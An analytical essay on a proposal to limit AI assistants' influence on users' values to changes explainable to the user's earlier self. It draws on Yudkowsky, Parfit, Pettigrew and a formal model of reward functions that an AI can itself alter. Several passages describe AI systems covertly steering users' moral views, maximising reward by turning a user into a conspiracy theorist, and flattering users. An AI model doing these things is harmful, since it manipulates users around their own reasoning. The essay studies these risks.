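# Limiting AI-driven value change to what could be explained to the person now

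## What the proposal says and where it comes from

Upbringing, work, friendship, loss and argument all change people's values over a lifetime. AI assistants are now another influence, since people ask them about relationships, politics and how to live. One proposal would limit that influence so that the harder a change in someone's values would be to explain to them now, the less an AI may do to bring it about. The idea of measuring a change by how hard it would be to explain comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper about what goal to give a superintelligent AI, though the rule for assistants goes further than the paper did.

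*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an AI assistant could lead someone astray, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. The assistant could leave the person believing that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It could press them, without their noticing, towards the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or it could draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. In the second case, the person has the facts right, but the assistant has changed how much the forest matters to them.

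The second case could also happen gradually over a year. The person asks the assistant about rents, the town budget, and a cousin who is out of work. Every answer is accurate but gives slightly more space to livelihoods than to wildlife. By the end of the year, the person no longer minds losing the forest and would sincerely say so. The company that trained the assistant may never have wanted this result.

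If a person's approval afterwards is enough to make a change in their values acceptable, an AI can justify any change by making it thorough enough that the person approves. If no change is acceptable, the AI has to hold people to whatever they valued on the day they first used it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns against this second policy because an AI that anchors users to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which people grow. In the paper's simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered the simulated population's welfare.

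No one knows how often assistants shift people's values in practice. Sharma and colleagues had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe cases of users handing their moral judgement over to the AI occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. The researchers detected no case in which the user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. This is weak reassurance, because they could examine only single conversations, which cannot show drift over a year, and users whose values have drifted have no particular reason to complain.

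### Beliefs, preferences and values

A belief is a view about how things are. A preference ranks one thing above another, and many preferences depend on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may lose the preference but still care about their teeth as much as before. Other preferences change because the person's basic evaluations change, as when someone grows tired of a favourite mustard and likes another brand better.

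Here, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake, and a value change is a lasting change in what they value. A taste for mustard is a trivial example. Sharma and colleagues use "value" only for deeper principles that guide a person's judgement across many situations, and the forest example concerns values of that kind. If the person drops their opposition because the assistant shows them a survey that found no rare species on the site, they have changed a belief, whereas if they drop it because wild places have come to matter less to them, they have changed a value.

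Some economists have doubted that the second kind of change happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable underlying preferences, so long as people's information and circumstances change. If they were right, there would be almost no value change to limit, and requiring AI systems to tell the truth would achieve most of what the proposal aims for. The Stanford entry argues against them, citing the way children outgrow their pleasures, and self-restraint, which makes little sense unless a person's motives can really change.

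The distinction between the two kinds of change is still not sharp. A fact can cause a value change without giving any reason for it. For example, news of a serious illness may leave an ambitious person indifferent to promotion. Telling the earlier, ambitious self about the illness would explain what caused the new attitude, but not why it is a good one to have.

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call second-order preferences. The standard example is a smoker who would prefer not to want cigarettes. An assistant that helps this smoker lose the craving changes what they want in a direction they had already chosen. The forest case is harder because the person may never have asked themselves whether they wanted to keep caring about wild places. Most people have no settled view on whether they want to keep most of their values.

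### Yudkowsky's measure of distance

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He uses "volition" to mean what a person wants in this corrected sense, not what they decide.

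His first example is a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B because he wants the diamond. He would change his request as soon as he learned the single fact that the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need whole fields of knowledge, new skills, perhaps more intelligence, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Even a crash course that worked would take years. Different versions of Fred could come out of it and write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those versions as himself. But some of his current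 wishes already apply. He would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the gap that is small in the first example and enormous in the second. He defines it by how difficult it would be to explain the volition to the person's current self and by "the degree to which the volition was extrapolated by firm steps". He also defines spread as the extent to which a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, as when the trained Freds write different code. Muddle is the extent to which the volition contradicts itself, as with someone who would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they did not.

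Yudkowsky distinguishes three degrees of distance. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the volition if someone explained it. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before it seemed "massively obvious in retrospect". At long distance, the present self cannot understand the volition at all, which he distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

The boxes are a short-distance case. Yudkowsky's medium-distance example is Fred deciding to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but in truth he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. He adds that we would probably count this as short distance if people routinely modified their own minds. The distance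 therefore depends partly on what a society is used to, as well as on the person and the change.

The grades also conflate understanding with agreement. Someone who understands an explanation but permanently rejects it fits none of the three. Yudkowsky gives a near example when he imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, though they would have had no trouble understanding what it was.

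### Two rules about influence

The same paper contains two rules about how far anyone may go on another person's behalf. In the one for human beings, Yudkowsky writes that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such guesses and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles it. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents with children.

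He does not extend this rule to AI. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he writes, and different precautions apply. To explain why, he describes a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred angrily orders the genie to stop arguing. Giving Fred such a genie seems to Yudkowsky hardly better than shooting him. But the example is a weaker objection to applying the friend's rule to an AI that declines to reshape Fred's values, because that AI would not be carrying out a fatal request.

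The other rule, which is for the AI, is that the case for making something happen should weaken faster than the case for preventing something as distance, spread and muddle increase. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He argues that steering the future into one narrow outcome takes more influence than ruling one out, and so demands more confidence.

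In the forest case, an AI might predict that the person would one day treasure the forest, but be unable to explain its reasons to them. Under the cheesecake rule, it should not try to make them treasure the forest. It could still advise them to wait before supporting the felling, which is irreversible.

### From weighing wishes to limiting change

Yudkowsky used distance to decide how much weight to give a predicted wish. He called distance, spread and muddle ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled. Later in the same paper, he demoted the rules about influence, including the one behind the cheesecake example, to optional features of a pleasant future, because he feared they would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later account of the idea, explains extrapolation at length without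 using any of these three terms.

Using distance to limit actual changes in people therefore extends Yudkowsky's idea. In the 2004 scheme, the AI works out what a better-informed Fred would want and acts on that, without needing to change Fred. The extension concerns an AI that would turn Fred into someone with different values. Yudkowsky also didn't propose that the AI explain itself to anyone. He guessed that arguing with people, or even showing them its reasoning, would hurt them, because he thought humanity ought to work out its own philosophy.

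The rule under assessment, the explanation limit, allows an AI to promote a value change only if explaining the change to the reference self would not be too hard. The reference self is the person as they were at a specified date, such as the forest's defender before the year of conversations. The rule omits the second half of Yudkowsky's definition, the firmness of the steps. This is a loss because a simple and appealing explanation can rest on a very shaky prediction.

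One reason to adopt such a rule is respect for the person. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The figure does not measure how many of them would accept influence that came with an explanation. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues more generally that power threatens equality and collective self-determination if its holders lack the authority to use it, even when they use it wisely and for good ends. People therefore have reason to care how the powerful reach a decision as well as what they decide. This argument is about political life and applies to a private conversation only by analogy. The analogy is closest where one company's assistant advises a large part of the public.

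An explanation also gives the person a chance to catch mistakes. AI systems estimate people's values moderately well. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports a study in which an AI's estimates of participants' values had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own answers, and 63.6% of the estimates fell within one point of the answer on the rating scale. The participants already held these values, and values that a person might come to hold are presumably harder to predict. But people are imperfect checkers too. Five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's portrait of their values to the one drawn from their own answers, and it is unclear whether they had learned something or simply deferred to the AI.

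Manipulation is influence that works by getting round a person's reasoning. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of these scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with one that kept to neutral topics. On a nine-point scale, the high ratings that the first chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and were 6.97 two weeks later. The low ratings that it tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed.

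The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the cause of the shift. The researchers infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, and changing how someone rates one scenario is much less than changing what they care about. Still, the result suggests that people cannot be relied on to spot such influence unaided.

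A duty to explain would reveal this kind of steering, provided that the AI gives the explanation. But a limit that only required the shift to be explainable could permit the entire shift in the experiment, because it takes one sentence to describe.

User satisfaction is no substitute for such a check. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions more favourably than the average conversation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) concludes that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for disclosure, reversibility and endorsement on reflection. This is also a sliding scale, but it depends on the strength of the influence, whereas *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit the size and speed of the shift. These rules will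 sometimes conflict with the explanation limit, because a small, slow change can be very hard to explain and a large one easy.

### The decisions in order

Applying the limit to a case like the forest requires several decisions. Their order matters because nobody can say how hard an explanation is before deciding who will hear it and what it must contain.

1. Whose judgement counts? The person who has finished the year of conversations approves of the change, and the person who began it might not have. Someone must choose the date of the reference self, and decide whether that self's verdict comes from the person, an outsider or the AI.
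2. What does the AI have to explain? It could be the new value alone, or also the reasons for it, the assistant's part in producing it, and what the company stands to gain.
3. How will anyone measure the difficulty, and how much is too much? Yudkowsky's three grades come with no units.
4. When does explaining turn into persuading? His medium grade allows for extended education and argument, and a year of argument may change the very person whose judgement was supposed to be the test.
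5. How can anyone tell whether a given AI model keeps to the limit, if its users do not notice when it steers them?
6. What should happen when no explanation would succeed? Some changes come through what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experience, which teaches a person something they could not have learned in any other way and alters their core preferences as well. Yudkowsky left an opening here. He could imagine handing the world over to a volition that nobody understands, but he "would want there to be a comprehensible reason" for doing it.
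7. Is it enough that the person could understand the change, or must they also agree to it beforehand, and can they take the agreement back once their values have begun to move?

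## Choosing whose judgement of the change counts

In the forest case, the person who starts using the assistant in January would object to losing their attachment to the forest, but by December they would not mind. To judge whether the change was acceptable, we could ask the January self, ask the December self, combine their answers, or work out what a better-informed version of the person would think. Philosophers have proposed all four approaches, mostly for decisions people make about their own lives. An AI complicates the choice because it can affect which self is available to ask.

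### The self before the change

The classic case for siding with the earlier self comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit a fortune from his aristocratic family, and he fears that he will then lose his ideals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts, he tells his wife that if this happens, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In Parfit's original, he also signs a document giving away the land. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. If he does ask in middle age, she has to choose between his earlier and later wishes.

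The young man has an unusually strong claim on her because he foresaw the change, named its likely cause and said he would count it as corruption, and she gave him her word. The forest's defender did none of this. The example therefore gives much stronger support to an earlier self who left instructions than to one who never considered the matter.

But if the older man really is someone else, it is also hard to see why the younger one should control his estate. The encyclopedia entry raises the same problem about dementia, where relatives may have to choose between the care a patient once asked for and the care the patient seems to want now. If the illness has produced a different person, following the earlier wishes is like imposing a stranger's wishes on the patient.

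An earlier self may not even give the same answer twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Six of the 60 choices in each session were repeated in every session, over a period of up to two weeks. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated choices about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, for instance by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

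Nobody in this study was trying to change the participants' minds, so a verdict the reference self gives on a single day could be partly noise. The noise is likely to be worst in the hard cases where a limit on influence matters most. Asking on several days would help, but it would not settle a further question. *Constructive Alignment* points out that people hold preferences at several levels, over shorter and longer periods, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. The forest's defender, for example, might want both cheaper housing this year and wild places for their grandchildren.

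### The self after the change

The later self at least knows what it is like to live with the new values. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on the later self's judgement in their test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. They consider a nudge legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no biases.

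*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains an objection that Sunstein himself, with L. A. Paul, raised to the test. A government might nudge someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. The person then bonds with the child and is sincerely glad. The nudge passes the test, even though the government steered them towards an end they did not have and knew that this would change their ends. The ideal conditions do not change this result, because nothing is wrong with the new parent's evidence or reasoning.

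In Pettigrew's other, harsher example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love that particular child and will not wish for a different one. She will therefore be glad she conceived when she did, but that is plainly a bad reason to do it.

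A later self can also regret the choice whichever way it is made. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the novel can meet, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had.

Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change would block the adoption nudge, since the childless person would have refused. But it also lets either the earlier or the later self veto a change, regardless of how much each cares about it.

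### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew's own solution lets all the selves count to some degree. A person facing a decision that may change their values should think of themselves as what Pettigrew later called "a corporate entity", made up of selves who value different things. For each option, the person estimates which selves would exist and how each would value the outcome, partly by looking at how other people's values changed after similar choices. They then give each self a weight, add up the weighted values, and choose the option with the highest expected total.

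One of Pettigrew's cases is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and conservation would suit her while police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace. As a police officer she would become more conformist, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Joining the police has a small advantage if all her selves count equally, but she should choose conservation if her present self counts for much more. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to weight the different selves.

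Paul replied in 2022 with two objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The first is that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests have to be balanced, when the difficulty was how to see them as oneself. The second is that it assumes the strength of one self's values can be measured against that of another's. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are hard. Pettigrew has a method for putting the selves' values on a common scale, but whether any such method succeeds is an open question.

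Paul's objection to treating future selves like other people is weaker when an AI is advising a user, because the AI isn't any of the user's selves anyway. The problem of how to compare those selves remains, and it is more serious when the AI can turn the user into someone who is easy to satisfy.

### A better-informed version of the person

The fourth candidate is a hypothetical adviser, a fully informed and fully rational version of the person. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what this adviser would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead. As with Yudkowsky's Fred and the two boxes, the actual Lonnie would accept this as soon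 as someone told him, since he wants to feel better.

Unlike the other judges, the adviser neither shares the earlier self's mistakes nor approves of a change merely because it has happened. But advising someone on values is harder than advising them on whether to drink milk. To advise someone on which life to lead, the adviser would have to know what living each life is like, and Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that taking in all this experience would alter the adviser's own character. The adviser may then care about very different things from the actual person, who can reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should matter to them.

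In a 1996 follow-up paper, Rosati turned that question into a requirement. The adviser's wishes count only if the actual person, thinking calmly and in ordinarily good conditions, would care about what someone in the adviser's position wanted for them. The forest's defender might defer to a version of themselves who had read every ecological survey of the site, but refuse to defer to one who had spent a year talking to a commercial assistant, even if that version knew more.

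Rosati's requirement and the explanation limit both make the verdict depend on the actual person, but at different points. Rosati requires the person to accept the adviser's standpoint, so they can still accept particular advice they cannot understand, as patients do with doctors. The explanation limit is stricter, since it requires that someone could explain the particular change to them. This strictness has a practical use with an AI because the ideal adviser does not exist. When an AI reports what a user's better-informed self would want, nobody can check its answer against the adviser's.

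### A model in which the AI can change the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put these disputes into a formal model. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard way of describing an agent that acts in steps and earns a reward at each one. The standard version has a single, fixed reward function, which assigns a number to every possible step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five elements:

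- a set S of states of the outside world
- a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person might be in, each covering whatever affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set A of actions open to the AI
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the AI's action
- a family of reward functions Rθ, one for each cognitive state θ, which record how the person would rate any step while in that state

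The AI's action affects the person's next cognitive state, so the AI can change the person who rates it. Each version of the person can rate any step, including steps that happen while they are in a different state. For example, a sober person can have a view about how friends should treat them when they are drunk.

A policy is a rule for choosing the AI's actions, and the horizon is the number of steps that count. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it gives the highest expected total of Rθ over the horizon. The setting is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state that the AI's actions could bring about. Someone then has to choose whose ratings to use, because the ratings don't determine that choice.

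The main example is Bob, who is either in his natural state or in an influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His ratings are as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
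| Influenced Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it, even if he recovers. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

### Why rating each moment as it comes favours influence

A natural way to avoid taking sides is to let Bob rate each step by the preferences he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. If Bob starts in his natural state and the AI does nothing for H steps, the total is 10 × H. If the AI always shows him conspiracy theories, natural Bob rates the first step at −100 and influenced Bob rates each remaining step at 100, for a total of −100 + 100 × (H − 1).

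| Number of steps | Total if the AI never influences Bob | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the higher figure in any row. Over two steps, the AI should leave Bob alone. From three steps on, it should turn him into a conspiracy theorist at once and keep him that way. Bob's original objection still counts, but only for the single step at which he still holds it.

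A stronger objection only delays the result. If natural Bob rated exposure at −10,000, influencing him would still produce a higher total reward from the 113th step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than the best average without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

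The AI may influence the person even when every version of the person objects. In another of their examples, the original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both prefer inaction. Over ten steps, however, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person at every step but the last earns 185, because the influenced self rates both options higher. The AI treats these more generous ratings as greater happiness, which is a numerical version of Paul's problem of comparison.

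A short horizon does not reliably prevent this kind of steering. An AI that considers only the next step has no reason to plan a slow change in the user's values, but it may choose clickbait, which pleases the user immediately and damages their trust later. Only an AI with a longer horizon would take the damage into account.

Weighted averages have a similar problem. Suppose the AI gives each of Bob's two viewpoints a fixed weight, a much simpler scheme than Pettigrew's. At each step, natural Bob prefers inaction by 110 points and influenced Bob prefers exposure by 200, so exposure wins if the weights are equal. Inaction wins only if natural Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight, and nothing in the ratings shows whether he should. Carroll and colleagues also doubt Pettigrew's approach because Bob's present ratings may already express how little he cares about being a contented conspiracy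 theorist. Giving that future self a separate weight would then overrule a judgement Bob has already made.

### How deferring to the first self produces lock-in

The alternative is to let the initial Bob rate every step. If he starts in his natural state, this protects him, since over ten steps he rates inaction at 100 and constant exposure at −1,000. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to recover, it will lead him back to them, because the initial Bob would want that. This is lock-in, in which a system keeps a person's values fixed and blocks changes they would have had good reason to make. Asking Bob again every month may not end it, since he will repeat his old answer if he is locked in.

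Deferring to the initial self can also push someone away from their initial values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to write and keep him writing after he comes to hate it. In the model, Derek then rates his life at −10 at every step, and the AI disregards those ratings.

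In a second story, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want the nudges, but once energised, she wants them even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same ratings and transitions as Bob. Many people would trust natural Bob's judgement over the conspiracy theorist's, and energised Diana's over tired Diana's. No general rule that uses only the ratings and transitions can give both answers.

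### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the AI. Each objective amounts to a choice of whose judgement counts. The last column shows what the AI would do if Bob began in his natural state.

| Objective | Who rates the AI's actions | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Influences him, over three or more steps |
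| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Influences him |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, with the AI forbidden to alter how he develops | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone |
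| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that the AI could bring about | Leaves him alone |

Developers often choose whose judgement counts without meaning to. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time roughly follows the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the final-reward objective, since people rate an answer after reading it. This may help explain why chatbots flatter. Carroll and colleagues add that both comparisons depend on simplifications, and that the chatbot training can also be seen as myopic.

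Several objectives protect Bob but fail in other cases. Under natural shifts reward, the AI would still push Derek into poetry, because without the AI he would have kept wanting to be a poet. A myopic AI leaves Bob alone if he hasn't yet been influenced, but keeps feeding him conspiracy theories if he has. The constrained objective rules out all influence, including the kind people want from a teacher or therapist.

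ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It first discards every policy that any reachable version of the person rates below the AI doing nothing. It then selects a Pareto-efficient policy from the rest, meaning that no other remaining policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. Natural Bob gives ten steps of inaction a total of 100, and each conspiracy theory the AI shows him lowers that total by 110, so he vetoes even a single exposure.

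Doing nothing always passes this test because it is compared with itself. Influenced Bob rates ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but his rating has no effect, since the AI needs everyone's consent to act and nobody's to stay idle. Each version of a person the AI could bring about adds another veto, even if that version will never exist. An AI following ParetoUD therefore leaves Diana on the couch. Pettigrew's before-and-after question is also biased towards inaction, though less strongly.

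The AI does act when the selves agree. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher all think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. Such agreement is most likely when the person is stuck or in difficulty, and least likely when their values conflict with the ones they would acquire. The explanation limit is meant for these cases of conflict.

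### Where the explanation limit fits

The explanation limit, which is not one of the eight objectives, resembles the initial-reward objective because the earlier self is the judge, but here the earlier self first hears the reasons for the change. In the model, an explanation is one of the AI's actions and alters the person's cognitive state. The judge is therefore Bob after he has heard the explanation but before he has undergone the value change.

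Requiring the AI to explain a change can distinguish two cases with identical ratings, because the ratings leave out reasons. The AI might point out to tired Diana that she has felt better after every workout this month and wants to sleep well tonight, which are reasons she already recognises. It would have to explain to natural Bob that if he sees enough conspiracy theories, he will come to like them. He would understand this, but it would give him no reason to accept the change.

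Bob has learned only what caused the change. An illness can likewise end someone's ambition without giving them a reason to abandon it, so the limit has to require an explanation that includes reasons as well as causes. Whether Bob's refusal should settle the matter is a separate question about consent.

The explanation limit carries less risk of lock-in than the initial-reward objective because it only restricts what the AI may promote. An AI that maximises the first Bob's ratings has a reason to pull him back whenever he changes. Under the limit, the AI has no such reason, so if Bob gives up conspiracy theories after talking to his sister, it can let him. But if influenced Bob is the reference self, the AI can help him out of his beliefs only with reasons he would accept, and he may not accept any.

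Even after hearing an explanation, the earlier self knows much less than Railton's adviser, who knows everything about every life open to the person. The earlier self has heard only the reasons for one change, so they make more mistakes. But unlike the adviser, they are a real person who can be asked for their judgement.

### When the earlier self judges badly

An AI might be able to bring a man who dislikes immigrants to care about them as much as he cares about his other neighbours. This change is easy to explain, so if the limit requires only that he could understand the explanation, the AI may go ahead even if he objects. But making a tolerant man hostile to immigrants is just as easy to explain, so the same limit permits that too. If the reference self must also agree to the change, the limit protects the tolerant man's values, but it also protects the first man's prejudice.

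This second version has a drawback, and how serious it is depends on who else can reach the prejudiced man. If he has colleagues, a daughter and a newspaper, he still has plenty of other influences. If the AI has become his main source of conversation, its restraint may help to preserve his views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns of this effect across a whole society, where many assistants personalised to their users' current preferences create feedback loops and slow the development of the society's values. The warning applies most directly to assistants that cater to a prejudice, and the explanation limit does not require an AI to do that.

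A misinformed person presents a different problem. Someone who mistakes the forest for degraded scrubland may see no point in any argument for caring about it, but their judgement rests on a false belief about the forest.

Deprivation affects people's values less visibly. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form when they unintentionally stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Amartya Sen, writing about poverty, similarly noted that people who have been deprived for a long time may reduce their desires to what seems feasible. A woman who grew up where girls did not go to school may say she does not want to study, and an account of what studying is like may not interest her. If her judgement of the explanation counts, the restriction she grew up with still influences whether the change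 is accepted.

Discounting every preference that people have adapted to their circumstances would be a mistake. A hearing adviser might assume that deaf people who value their community have merely made the best of a loss, when the community has distinctive goods that hearing people do not share. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal should separate these from the rest. But this test relies on the person's own judgement, which deprivation may have damaged.

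The worst case is a reference self that an AI has already manipulated. Influenced Bob is confident and consistent but wrong, and his confidence comes from the AI. Using him as the reference self means the limit protects the result of the manipulation from correction, which benefits the AI that influenced him first.

### Repairing the choice of reference self

One remedy is to correct factual errors before asking the person to judge the change. This works well for the person with the mistaken belief about the scrubland. The AI shows them the survey, and they judge any proposed change in their values with an accurate picture of the forest. It also helps with a prejudice that rests on false crime statistics, but not with one the person would still hold after seeing the true figures.

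Correction is less neutral than it sounds. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's ratings mix their beliefs with their preferences, and that separating the two itself involves value judgements. An AI that chooses which errors to correct can also steer someone without lying, as the assistant in the forest case did. A safer version would correct only errors that an outsider could check, regardless of which side they favour. Even this would fail with influenced Bob, who distrusts the sources that anyone would use.

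For Bob, a better remedy is to choose a reference self from before the AI's influence, which in the forest case is the person in January. This is the most important remedy because it stops the AI from benefiting from its own earlier steering. But it requires some evidence of what the person valued then. If nobody asked them, the AI or its developer has to reconstruct the earlier self, and both have an interest in the result.

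An early date also becomes less suitable with time. Someone who began using an assistant at fifteen and is now forty has changed through work, love and grief, and it would be absurd to let the teenager judge. The natural shifts objective deals with this by referring to the person they would have become without the AI, but nobody can observe that person. Carroll and colleagues assume in their model that they can compare the AI's actions with a policy of doing nothing. In practice, the date will sometimes have to move, but if it moves forward after every small change, the AI could win approval for a large change one piece at a time.

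This remedy does not help some other people at all. If someone joined a cult before ever using an AI, other people had already manipulated their reference self. A child who has talked to an assistant since learning to speak has no earlier self to consult, and neither the child nor the parents can say what the child's values would have been without the assistant. Someone else has to make the judgement for children, as already happens with schooling.

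A third remedy is to restrict only the changes the AI promotes, and leave people free to seek changes in themselves. Pettigrew's character Giang, for example, values seriousness in everything and cannot understand how anyone could value frivolity, yet he would like to value it a little more. He expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Explaining to him what is good about frivolity might well fail. But that would be an odd reason to stop an AI from helping him, since he has asked for the change and knows roughly where it leads.

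The same exception would cover the smoker who wants to lose the craving, and the woman who dismissed studying but then asks what an evening class would involve. It therefore helps some people whose earlier selves judge badly, because they can begin a change that the AI isn't allowed to begin for them, but it doesn't help those who never ask.

The exception should be read narrowly, because asking for information is not the same as asking for new values. The forest's defender asked every question in that year of conversations, but did not ask to care less about the forest. Giang qualifies because he wants the change itself and wanted it before the AI had any part in it.

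Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows why that second condition matters. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. She may simply have changed her mind, in which case the assistant faces the choice that the young Russian left to his wife. But the assistant may have learned in training that users are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about health, and it may have been soothing Alice's for months. Her request would look the same either way, so someone would have to read the earlier conversations to tell the two cases apart.

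## Deciding what has to be explained

Suppose that the reference self in the forest case is the person in January, before the year of conversations begins. There are four different things about the coming change that the assistant could explain to that person:

- the new value, which is that by December they will care less about wild places and more about people's livelihoods
- the reasons for it, such as high rents, the town's thin budget and a cousin who needs work
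- the process that will produce it, which is a year of accurate answers that give slightly more space to livelihoods than to wildlife
- its effects on their life, such as dropping their opposition to the building project and drifting away from friends who still oppose it

Someone also has to decide how the person must respond for the explanation to succeed. The person might only have to understand the explanation, meaning they could put it in their own words and say what follows from it. They might have to find the change reasonable, as something a sensible person could undergo. They might have to agree to the change, or merely not object to it.

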